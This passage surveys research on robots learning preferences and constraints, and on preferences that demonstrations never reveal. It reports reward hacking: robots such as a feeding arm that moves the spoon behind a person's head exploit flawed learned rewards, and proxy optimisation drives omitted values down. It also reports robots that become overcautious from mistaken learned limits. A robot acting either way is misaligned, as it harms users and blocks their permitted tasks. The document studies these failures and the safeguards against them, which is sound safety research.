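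Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models each shopper's purchase or rating history, and neither model scored better in any domain. This is a warning for systems that rely on indirect feedback, because a preference that someone hasn't formed can't have shaped what they did. Some preferences form only when people learn that their first choice is unavailable. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, includes simulated users who ask for something the shop doesn't have and settle for an alternative after the agent fails to find it.

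CoShop's shoppers have a target before the conversation begins, so the assistant has a right answer to find. A person who is unsure about a robot behind their chair may not have a preference yet, and the robot's behavior in its first weeks may influence what they come to want.

### Why a good test score can hide an omission

Developers usually check a learned proxy on held-out data, a part of the recordings that they didn't use for training. Success there shows that the proxy hasn't merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out recordings come from the same corridor, with the same cups and the same reader. If $e(x)$ is the proxy's error rate in situation $x$, and $p(x)$ is the share of recordings in which that situation occurs, the test measures

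$$\sum_x p(x)\, e(x).$$

A situation that never occurred has a share of zero, so the proxy can be wrong about it every time without affecting the result. The result also doesn't show whether the proxy includes a limit that never restricted a choice. On the winter trips, for example, a proxy would make the same predictions with or without a term for noise.

Even a few errors can matter a great deal once the robot starts planning. Suppose the robot can choose among 10,000 paths, and the proxy wrongly scores ten bad ones above all the rest. On randomly chosen test paths, the proxy would be right about 99.9% of the time. But the planner takes the path with the highest score, which is one of the ten bad ones.

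Tien and colleagues measured this gap on three simulated tasks. A program that knew the true reward compared pairs of runs, and the researchers trained a network on 52,326 of these comparisons to predict reward. They tested the network on 1,770 comparisons between 60 other runs, then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
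|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the unsuccessful robot scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so the robots hadn't simply failed to learn what the network rewarded.

The problem was causal confusion, in which a learner treats something that merely accompanies success as its cause. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In front of the mouth, the signed distance equals the ordinary distance, and at the mouth both are zero. But 10 cm behind the mouth the signed distance is −10 cm, which the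 learned reward scored higher than feeding the person. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved its performance. This didn't help with the feeding task, where the misleading measurement was the spoon's position, which the reward does depend on.

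A higher test score didn't reliably mean a better reward either. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of human error in the comparisons. With two of them, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting robots did far worse. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data (another held-out set) produced worse behaviour than models that trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

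These networks had to learn the whole task from comparisons. A system that already knows the task reward and learns only a side-constraint would avoid some of these failures. For example, it would get no reward for putting the spoon behind the head if the task rewards only food in the mouth. But the learned penalty can contain the same kind of mistake. If loud passes in the recordings were usually also close, the robot may learn a penalty for closeness alone and keep making noise from two metres away.

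Accuracy on comparisons also measures only whether the proxy puts runs in the right order. If the constraint is soft in the sense that it only has to hold on average, the size of the costs matters too. Suppose 99 runs out of 100 cost nothing and one costs 50. The average is 0.5, which exceeds a ceiling of 0.2. A proxy that gives the bad run a cost of 5 still ranks it last, but the average falls to 0.05, so the robot appears to comply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found a similar mismatch in its experiments. The true costs had a heavy tail, meaning that a few were very large, but the costs learned with the standard model of comparisons did not.

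### What happens when something changes

While conditions stay the same, something other than the proxy may protect the omitted preference, just as carrying full cups kept the corridor robot quiet. A change in conditions can remove that protection. A new task may let the robot drive faster, and a new room may contain a camera as well as a laptop. A taller robot may block the reading lamp, which the old one never did. A new user may dislike being approached from behind, which the last one didn't mind.

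Amin and colleagues tested learned rewards on more than 50 objects that their robot arms hadn't encountered in training. In one task, a robot that had seen someone pack a paintbrush had to work out which other objects belonged in a bag of art supplies. Matching by appearance or name put a broomstick and a toothbrush closer to the paintbrush than modelling clay. Matching by the purpose that a language model inferred from the demonstrations worked better. It was about 7% better than the next best method at predicting which of two runs the person would prefer on two simpler tasks, and about 20% better on two harder ones. But Amin and colleagues warn that language models may infer a purpose at the wrong level of generality, such as packing painting supplies when the person wanted art supplies.

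*ILCL* found more severe failures when it transferred learned limits to larger and rearranged spaces, uneven surfaces and more steeply tilted holes. Five earlier methods broke the true limit in more than 85.9% of runs, with one exception on one task. The change of setting explains only part of this. The limits depended on the order of events, which most of these methods couldn't express, and the methods had also done badly in the settings where they were trained.

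In the wine glass experiments, a predictor of which paths a person would reject was almost as accurate when trained on someone else's brain recordings. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learned rewards can transfer if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics, but that collecting such demonstrations takes a lot of resources.

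### A budget with one term missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much damage an omission can do. In its model, a state of the world $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's true utility $U(s)$ increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall. The robot maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

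If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by lowering one of them a little and using the freed resources to increase a scored attribute.

For example, suppose a household robot has three free hours a day to divide among tidying ($x_1$ hours), fetching things ($x_2$ hours) and being switched off ($x_3$ hours), which gives the user some quiet. The user's true utility is $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} + \sqrt{x_3}$, but the robot has learned only the proxy $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$. At $(1, 1, 1)$, true utility is 3, the highest possible, and the proxy is 2. The robot can raise the proxy to about 2.45 by moving to $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$, but this lowers true utility to about 2.45 as well.

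The reader loses about 18% of the original utility, which is a limited loss. If utility is instead $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + \ln x_3$ and the robot learns only the first two logarithms, the loss has no limit, because each halving of the quiet time lowers utility by the same amount. The table shows both versions as the robot uses up the quiet time.

| Hours of quiet | Hours each of tidying and fetching | Proxy, with roots | True utility, with roots | True utility, with logarithms |
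|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 2.94 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.41 | 2.72 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 2.45 | 2.55 | −3.80 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.45 | 2.45 | falls without limit |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers the unlimited case. It assumes that, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either infeasible or worse than $u$. Then, for every $u$, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, maximising any continuous proxy that strictly increases in the attributes it covers will eventually take true utility below $u$, whatever the optimisation method.

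The proof extends the argument about the final state. The set of states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. Shifting a little more from the omitted attribute to one the proxy measures raises the score further. A robot that keeps improving its score must therefore end up outside the set, where utility is below $u$.

The logarithmic version meets these conditions if we measure each attribute by its logarithm, which has no lower limit. In the version with roots, the loss is limited because the hours of quiet can't fall below zero, where the reader still has a utility of 2.45.

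### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only if the omitted preference competes with something the robot is trying to increase. If the reader dislikes the colour of the robot's status light, and changing it would neither speed up nor slow down a delivery, the robot has no reason to make the colour worse. Satisfying one preference can also help satisfy another. In winter, for example, the limit on spilling also kept the robot quiet. The model excludes such cases because it assumes that lowering one attribute always frees resources for the others.

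For an omission to cause a large loss, the robot also has to keep optimising. In the table, a robot that stops at half an hour of quiet has made about half the possible gain in the proxy, while, with roots, the reader has suffered only a tenth of the possible loss. A delivery robot gains little more once it has saved the last few seconds on a trip. If it has learned a comfort margin as a ceiling on shortfall, it also gains nothing from exceeding the margin, so it won't sacrifice quiet for extra clearance. A mild optimiser with a learned margin may therefore lose little from an omission.

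Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps in optimising even an incomplete proxy raise true utility if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource and the robot wastes nothing. If the household robot started with two hours of quiet and half an hour each of tidying and fetching, true utility would rise from 2.83 to 3 as it moved towards an hour of each. Optimising the same proxy beyond that point would lower true utility.

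Time, energy, space and attention are limited in every home and office, so preferences often compete. In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two of these the proxy covered. Better planners also make an existing omission more harmful. If an upgrade lets the robot find useful work for the last half hour, the robot moves further down the table even though its proxy hasn't changed.

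Serious harm does not always require strong optimisation either. An agent freeing up disk space can delete the only copy of a thesis in one step. The theorem shows that omissions can cause arbitrarily large losses, but the likely loss for a particular robot depends on how quickly the omitted thing can run out and whether anyone can restore it.

### Habits mistaken for limits

A learned constraint can also include limits that nobody has. Suppose the person who demonstrates the coffee run always walks down the left side of the corridor because the light switch is there. The right side is quicker, and the robot's task reward has no term for the light, so the robot infers that a rule forbids the right side and learns to avoid it. When boxes block the left side, the robot stops and waits even though the right side is clear.

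The same mistake can cause both kinds of error. A robot that has learned to avoid laptops will carry coffee over a camera and refuse to carry a dry book past a laptop. More data of the same kind makes the robot more confident in the wrong rule.

Treating a means as an end can do just as much harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example with a highly rewarded final goal and an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching it. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state just a twentieth of the goal's value, the best policy under that reward is to stay there forever, because after reaching the goal the robot would have to spend a long time elsewhere before it could get any more reward. A robot that learned to value standing by the light switch could get stuck in the same way.

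A robot can also learn a limit that the demonstrator needed but the robot does not, because the limit depends on how quickly the demonstrator could stop. A trolley that moves at 1 m/s and slows by 0.5 m/s each second needs 1 m to stop. A robot moving at the same speed that slows by 2 m/s each second needs 0.25 m. If the robot learns its limit from the trolley, it will start braking four times as far from the wall as it has to.

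In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) trained a constraint learner on simulated cars that drove around a circular obstacle. The learner marked a larger area as unsafe for the less agile car. The researchers argue from theory that applying a limit learned from a less agile machine to a more agile one makes the second machine overcautious. A limit learned from a highly agile demonstrator adds no needless caution to a less agile machine, provided that machine plans far enough ahead to detect which collisions it will soon be unable to avoid.

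Limits that a robot infers by mistake tend to last. A robot that never uses the right side of the corridor collects no evidence that it may, and few people press a stop button because a robot is being too careful. One mistaken limit can waste little time, since an unnecessary 8-second detour on 30 trips a day adds up to 4 minutes. But several together can leave a robot with no permitted route. Somebody then has to relax one of them, and the demonstrations alone don't show which are real.

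## How can a system guard against preferences it was never shown?

A robot that spent the winter carrying full cups has no evidence about whether its user minds motor noise, and more of the same trips wouldn't provide any. Rather than take the missing evidence as permission, it can act as if the noise might matter, ask about it, fall back on what most people dislike, or follow a rule written before it arrived. Each approach protects some unstated preferences and misses others, and each also stops the robot from doing some things its user would have liked.

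### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. In the lava-free places she has in mind, a reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it produce the same behaviour, so her choice of the first is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

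To express this, the method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by what the designer really wants:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights Alice wrote, $w$ is a candidate for the weights she really wants, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The vector $\tilde\phi$ gives the average feature totals, such as squares of grass crossed, when a robot follows her written reward in that environment. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is, $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

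If the training environment has no lava, the lava total is zero whichever reward she writes. The lava weight then drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$, so the robot's belief about lava does not change. One of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, so the same reasoning applies to a limit that a robot learned from real demonstrations.

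Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the weight on a lava square could be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, each step costs 1, and the robot can take 6 steps across one lava square or 10 steps around it. On average the lava counts for nothing, so the short route scores −6 and the detour −10. A robot that maximises the average walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of candidates $w_i$ from the distribution above and plan for the worst of them at each step:

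$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\, \min_i\; w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t).$$

The short route now scores −16, and the robot takes the detour.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer measures all features relative to one particular action, that action scores zero under every candidate reward function, and the robot will choose it unless an alternative is better under all of them. In the paper's preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average of the features in training. When in doubt, a robot using this average falls back on what it would have done in the training environments.

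### The lava experiment

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava, and the researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square. Robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

A second version tested the robot with misleading measurements. Two sensors agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but in the test, lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The same caution would have helped the feeding robot in the last section, which moved the spoon behind the head. Its recordings fitted ordinary distance from the mouth about as well as signed distance, so a robot that considered both measures would have had a reason to keep the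 spoon in front of the face.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. It still tended to avoid lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, because some candidate rewards that fitted the training terrain happened to penalise lava. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target.

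The method therefore covers situations that never arose and limits that never affected a choice, provided some candidate reward can express them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values would probably not represent what Alice wants, so the method couldn't be expected to work. They tested it only in small gridworlds, with a simple model of the designer's mistakes and no human designers.

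A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. A coffee robot that has learned only about laptops would rightly keep the cup away from the camera, but it would also avoid a new coaster that the reader put out for it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidate reward functions, and a familiar spot on the table will usually beat the coaster on that measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

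### How strict to be after a few demonstrations

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer choose how cautious the learned constraint should be. The developer supplies demonstrations and a confidence level $\lambda$, and the method returns a constraint that, with that confidence, should be at least as strict as the true one.

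In their driving example, $\phi(\tau)$ is the share of people who would judge a run $\tau$ to be safe. Because this share is unknown, the method represents it by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions, and uses a low estimate $\phi^*$ in place of the average:

$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) \ge \lambda .$$

Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior and the only evidence is $n$ demonstrations that closely resemble the run. The distribution is then Beta$(n+1, 1)$, and $\phi^* = (1-\lambda)^{1/(n+1)}$. After four demonstrations, the mean estimate is that 83% of people would accept the run, but the lower bound at 90% confidence is only 63%. After 49 demonstrations, the mean is 98% and the lower bound is 95%. The constraint is therefore strict when there are few demonstrations and relaxes as they accumulate. In practice, a neural network compares each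 run with the demonstrations and outputs the two parameters of the distribution.

At a confidence of 70%, the share of runs that broke the true limit fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots. Every method did badly on the fifth, a pendulum. With 150 demonstrations on a simulated walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced violations but also the task reward. Subramanian and colleagues found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance on their tasks.

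Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can use this trade-off to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. If the strict constraint leaves the robot too slow to be useful, the developer can collect more and try again. On the walking robot, 300 demonstrations gave more reward than 100 at the same confidence.

The tests compare confidence that a constraint is strict enough with how often runs break the true limit, but the two need not match. With 70% confidence, the robot could still break the limit in more than 30% of runs, because a constraint that is too loose in one doorway could fail on every trip through it. The confidence also covers only what the network receives as input. A thousand demonstrations of careful driving past laptops would make the robot very confident about laptops, and it would be just as confident if the reader hated the noise.

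### Choosing what to ask

A robot can ask about a gap instead of steering around it, but people have limited patience for questions. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, propose adaptive feedback selection, which decides both where to ask and in what format. The formats include approving an action, correcting it, ranking two actions, demonstrating a safe one and letting the robot track the person's gaze. The method works in rounds:

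1. It groups the robot's possible states into clusters with similar features. In a room with vases, one cluster might hold the squares with a vase on carpet and another those with a vase on a hard floor.
2. It samples states to ask about, at least one from each cluster. More come from clusters where the latest answers differed most from what the robot's previous model predicted, since those answers show where the model was wrong.
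3. It picks one format for the whole round, taking into account the effort each format demands and how likely the person is to respond.
4. It turns the answers into labels (no side effect, mild or severe) and trains a classifier that extends them to states nobody asked about.
5. It repeats this until it has used up its budget of questions. The labels then become penalties of 0, 5 and 10 in the robot's plan.

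The third step uses the formula

$$f^* = \arg\max_{f}\left[\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}\,\right],$$

where $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person answers in format $f$, $C(f)$ is its cost, $t$ is the round, $n_f$ counts the answers received in that format so far and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely used. $V_f$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the feedback collected so far and what the classifier predicts after training on it.

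Anand and Saisubramanian call $V_f$ the information gain and say that the method picks the format with the most of it, but the printed formula favors formats with less because $V_f$ is in the denominator. If two formats each have a cost of 1 and always get an answer, and their values of $V_f$ are 0.1 and 0.5, their first terms are 10 and 2, so the formula favors the format with the smaller $V_f$. This could be sensible if a small mismatch means that the classifier learned easily from that format. But $V_f$ would then measure leftover error rather than information gain, and a format that only confirmed what the robot already predicted would also score well. $V_f$ also starts at zero for every format, so the first round divides by zero. The experiments presumably used a variant of the formula.

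Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated domains. A delivery robot in a city could damage grass, a second robot could break vases, a third could push an unwrapped box across a hazard zone, and a chicken in the Atari game Freeway could be hit by cars. In all four, the method's side-effect penalties were similar to or lower than those of the other ways of choosing questions. The table shows how much avoiding side effects reduced task performance, where lower numbers are better.

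| Domain | Ignoring side effects | Adaptive feedback selection | Knowing the true penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box pushing | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 1,726.5 | 3,759.8 |

In the vase domain, the trip cost for the robot that learned from questions was 75% higher than for one that ignored vases, and 16% higher than for one that knew the true penalties. In Freeway, respecting the limit also helps with the task, because every collision sends the chicken back.

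Software gave the answers in every test except Freeway, which used recordings of human players. The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows which formats the person prefers. Real answers come late, as with the stop button, and the method can also record them wrongly. If a person ranks two actions that are both safe, it picks one at random and records the other as unacceptable.

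For omitted preferences, the first step matters most. The designer chose the features that define the clusters, and used only two or three in three of the domains. The robot also starts by assuming that every action is safe. It may quickly learn that vases on hard floors matter more than vases on carpet, but it won't ask about noise, because no cluster separates loud states from quiet ones.

### Errands chosen for what they reveal

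The vase far from Alice's path went unprotected because none of her trips showed whether she would avoid it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method that requests demonstrations to fill such gaps. The method uses the KKT conditions to identify the constraint at points where a demonstration reaches it. It then fits a Gaussian process to those points, which estimates the constraint at every location and how uncertain each estimate is.

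The method then draws several plausible versions of the constraint from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It chooses a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted route between them should touch the boundary there. If the demonstrator detours around the suspected obstacle, that confirms it, and if they go straight through, that rules it out. In the corridor, the system would ask the person to fetch something from the shelf just beyond the vase.

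For a simulated quadcopter, the learned constraint misclassified 0.8% of 27,000 test points, compared with 5.8% when the starts and goals were random. For a simulated wheeled robot with three differently shaped obstacles, the error was at most 0.4%, compared with 0.9% to 5.1% for random starts and goals. Most of the improvement came near the boundaries. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a real robot arm.

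An optimiser computed the simulated demonstrations, always taking the smoothest short path, and the method was given that objective. A person asked to run a string of odd errands may not walk so efficiently. The method can also request a forbidden start or goal, because it required only a 55% probability, under its model, that each was permitted, and in one step only 30%. That is harmless in a simulation, but in a home the robot might ask someone to set a cup down where nobody should put one. The method also searches only for forbidden regions in a space the designer has chosen, such as positions in a room, so it can find an unseen vase but not a dislike of noise.

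### Asking which features matter

A comparison between two passes shows which one the reader preferred but not why. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask for the reason. In their main task, a person compares two mushrooms, says which is better on individual features such as colour or smell, and describes in words which features the choice was based on.

The method then assumes that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. It creates new training examples by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's answer. If the person mentions one of six features, the other five can be swapped in any combination, so a single answer can yield up to 31 further examples.

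The researchers tested this against ordinary comparisons with 36 people in three groups of 12. The extra information produced more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons, especially when few features mattered. People who described the important features didn't report significantly more frustration or difficulty than those who only made comparisons, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. People who judged every feature separately, without describing which mattered, found the task harder and took longer.

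This assumption is risky for a side-constraint. If the reader says the wider pass was better "because of the distance", the method may generate examples in which the loud pass and the quiet one swap noise levels and the answer stays the same. These examples count as evidence that noise doesn't matter, even though the reader never mentioned noise. Peng and colleagues limit the damage by swapping only the values in the pair the person saw, instead of treating the feature as irrelevant everywhere. A more cautious robot could treat unmentioned features as unknown, but it would learn more slowly.

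The researchers also gave participants their reward functions, so the participants always knew what they were supposed to want. Someone who hasn't formed a preference yet may need a short, easily reversed trial before it makes sense to ask what they want.

### When no known feature explains a push

The methods so far require the robot or its designer to suspect a gap. Sometimes the person's feedback reveals it. Suppose a robot's only feature is distance from the table, and someone keeps turning the cup upright in its grip. The push-based method described earlier can interpret each push only as a correction to that distance, so it changes how high the arm travels, and the person has to push again.

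In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well any of its explanations fits the person's behaviour. The robot infers the person's rationality coefficient, $\beta$ here, together with the weights $\theta$ on the known features, whereas other methods based on the noisy-choice model fix $\beta$ in advance. If the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every possible $\theta$, they are most likely pursuing something the robot has no feature for.

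Suppose the person can either push the robot or leave it alone, and every setting of the known features makes the push 3 seconds worse than doing nothing. A person with a $\beta$ of 2 per second would push with a probability of about 0.25%, and one with a $\beta$ of zero with a probability of 50%. One such push therefore favours a $\beta$ of zero, meaning that none of the robot's features explain the push, by about 200 to 1. If some setting made the push 3 seconds better than doing nothing, the push would favour the higher $\beta$ by only 2 to 1. The robot therefore loses confidence in its features faster than it gains it, which is useful when it might be missing something.

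The robot then scales its learning by the probability $q$ that its known features explain the push:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\, q\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big].$$

This update differs from the earlier one only in the factor $q$ and the sign, which changes because the weights now multiply costs. In the easy corridor, the reader's first push raised the weight on discomfort by 2. If $q$ were 10%, the same push would raise it by about 0.2.

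In a test of the detection method, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features covered efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right explanation, and the other two came too close to the laptop. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that none of the robot's features covered, confidence was low for every explanation.

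When the person started in a different position but the arm's start and end stayed the same, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. From those paths, the robot wrongly concluded with high confidence that the aim was to protect the laptop. Other demonstrations took a short path past the laptop, which no feature known to the robot explained. When the robot learned from all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence dropped again, although protecting the laptop remained the most likely explanation. A robot in a home might not get that correction, because it might see only the misleading demonstrations.

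False alarms also happen. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, while the best motion under the robot's cost function was straight down. A single demonstration therefore left the robot unsure about a feature it had, but all 12 together led it to the right answer.

Detection only limits the damage, because the robot that ignores the unexplained push still doesn't know to keep the cup upright, so it has to ask. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that people should teach robots missing features directly instead of having robots infer them from ordinary demonstrations. For example, the person could tilt the cup slowly and tell the robot that the tilt is what they care about.

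Bobu and colleagues also warn that the more a robot's cost function can express, the more easily it can fit any single input, and the harder it becomes to tell a missing feature from noise. The alarm therefore works best for short lists of features like theirs. A large neural network could fit a push that keeps a cup upright using some combination of its existing measurements, and the alarm would not go off. The alarm also depends on someone pushing the robot, so it can't help when people don't notice the problem or can't reach the robot.

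### Starting from what most people want

Language models can fill part of this gap because their training text mentions many preferences that a designer would forget. After a demonstration that involved only a laptop, a model could suggest "keep liquids away from electronics". The cautious planner could then consider this as a candidate, or the person could confirm it as a feature.

In the household chores described earlier, when GPT-5.5 had no recordings of the person, it usually guessed correctly where things go but seldom guessed the right order of steps. The work on inferring purposes found that the model can also propose rules that are too narrow or too broad. For example, a rule to keep liquids away from anything valuable is too broad because it would stop the robot from setting coffee on a good table.

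Privacy is harder to protect because a violation may leave no visible trace. A robot that notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen can infer that someone has diabetes, and that person can't object to an inference they don't know about. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty on what the robot infers as well as on what it does. The robot would learn each user's penalty from instructions, corrections and cues such as a lowered voice. The paper argues for this approach without testing it, and cites benchmarks in which language models often failed to match people's expectations about privacy.

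Errors in general knowledge also affect the same people every time. If 80% of users want a robot to announce itself before it enters a room, a model that always proposes this is right for those users, but the user with a sleeping baby gets the wrong behaviour every day. A designer can reduce this problem by treating the proposal as a starting belief that evidence can change, instead of a fixed rule. Suppose the robot begins 80% sure that the user wants an announcement, and then sees evidence for silence as strong as the single demonstration in the first section, which favoured one candidate by about 6 to 1. Its belief that the user wants silence rises from 20% to 60%.

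### A fixed floor under the learned margin

Some limits are too important to leave to inference. In the wine glass experiments, people disagreed mainly about borderline paths, which suggests that engineers should write the limit that prevents injury and the robot should learn only how much more room each person wants.

For clearance, the fixed part can come from the robot's own brakes. A robot moving at speed $v$, with a reaction delay $\tau$ and a braking rate $a$, needs a distance of $v\tau + v^2/(2a)$ to stop. If $m$ is the learned margin, the rule is

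$$d \;\ge\; \max\!\Big(m,\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\Big).$$

The second term, the robot's stopping distance, is a hard constraint. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs 35 cm to stop from 1 m/s. If the reader's silence leads the robot to learn a margin of 10 cm, it still keeps 35 cm at that speed. The rule also protects a visitor on crutches who never supplied any data.

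If the robot always had to stay at least 35 cm away from people, it couldn't hand anyone a cup. Because the stopping distance depends on speed, it falls to 8 cm at 0.4 m/s and to zero when the robot stands still, so the robot can approach slowly and let the person reach for the cup. A rule that follows the physical danger more closely therefore blocks fewer useful actions. It still blocks some. A robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them while moving, so it needs a separate rule about force.

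A written limit protects only what its author thought of, but a mild general penalty on change can protect some of the rest. In the gridworld tests, both general penalties protected the far-away vase that the method based on Alice's behaviour missed. However, they also discouraged the robot from using a battery that Alice wanted it to use.

The household robot from the last section shows how hard it is to set such a penalty. It divides three hours among tidying, fetching and being switched off, and its learned proxy gives no weight to the quiet while it is off. Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of $\mu$ for each hour it takes from quiet time. Under the square-root version of the proxy, if the robot starts from the ideal schedule of one hour each, it initially gains 0.5 per hour of quiet it takes. Any $\mu$ of at least 0.5 therefore protects the quiet. Nobody has to tell the robot that quiet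 matters, as long as it can detect how the day has changed.

If the day starts instead with two hours of quiet and half an hour each of tidying and fetching, the user would be better off with less quiet. A penalty of 0.5 lets the robot move to the ideal schedule, which raises the user's utility from 2.83 to 3. A penalty of 0.8 keeps the schedule and the user's utility where they are, because the first bit of extra work is worth only 0.71 per hour.

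The right penalty also depends on the user. If the user's utility is logarithmic in quiet, so that losing all of it is unboundedly bad, a penalty of 0.5 is too weak to stop the robot from using up the whole hour. A hard minimum of half an hour of quiet would limit the loss in utility to 0.25, but somebody would have to think of quiet beforehand to set that minimum.

Software agents face the same choice. An agent that frees up disk space could move files to the trash instead of deleting them, which would save the only copy of a thesis. But files in the trash usually still take up space, so the agent hasn't done its job until somebody empties it. Waiting a week before permanent deletion gives the user time to object, but the disk stays full during that week. A delay doesn't help with a report the agent has already shared with strangers, because it can't make them forget what they read.

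The safeguards differ most in what they need to have in place before the omission occurs.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design with cautious planning | Situations that never arose and limits that never affected a choice | Limits that no candidate reward can express |
| Confidence-aware constraint inference | Limits that are too loose because demonstrations are scarce | Anything absent from the model's inputs |
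| Questions and requested demonstrations | Known features in untested places | Features nobody listed, people nobody asks, preferences not yet formed |
| Low confidence in unexplained feedback | A missing feature that makes someone push or demonstrate | A missing feature that resembles a known one, and any problem that draws no feedback |
| Limits proposed by a language model | Common preferences, including those of bystanders | Unusual personal preferences |
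| Fixed safety limits | Foreseen dangers, for everyone present | Dangers nobody foresaw, and personal comfort |
| Mild penalty on change | Lasting changes that nobody listed | Discomfort that leaves no trace, such as a close pass |
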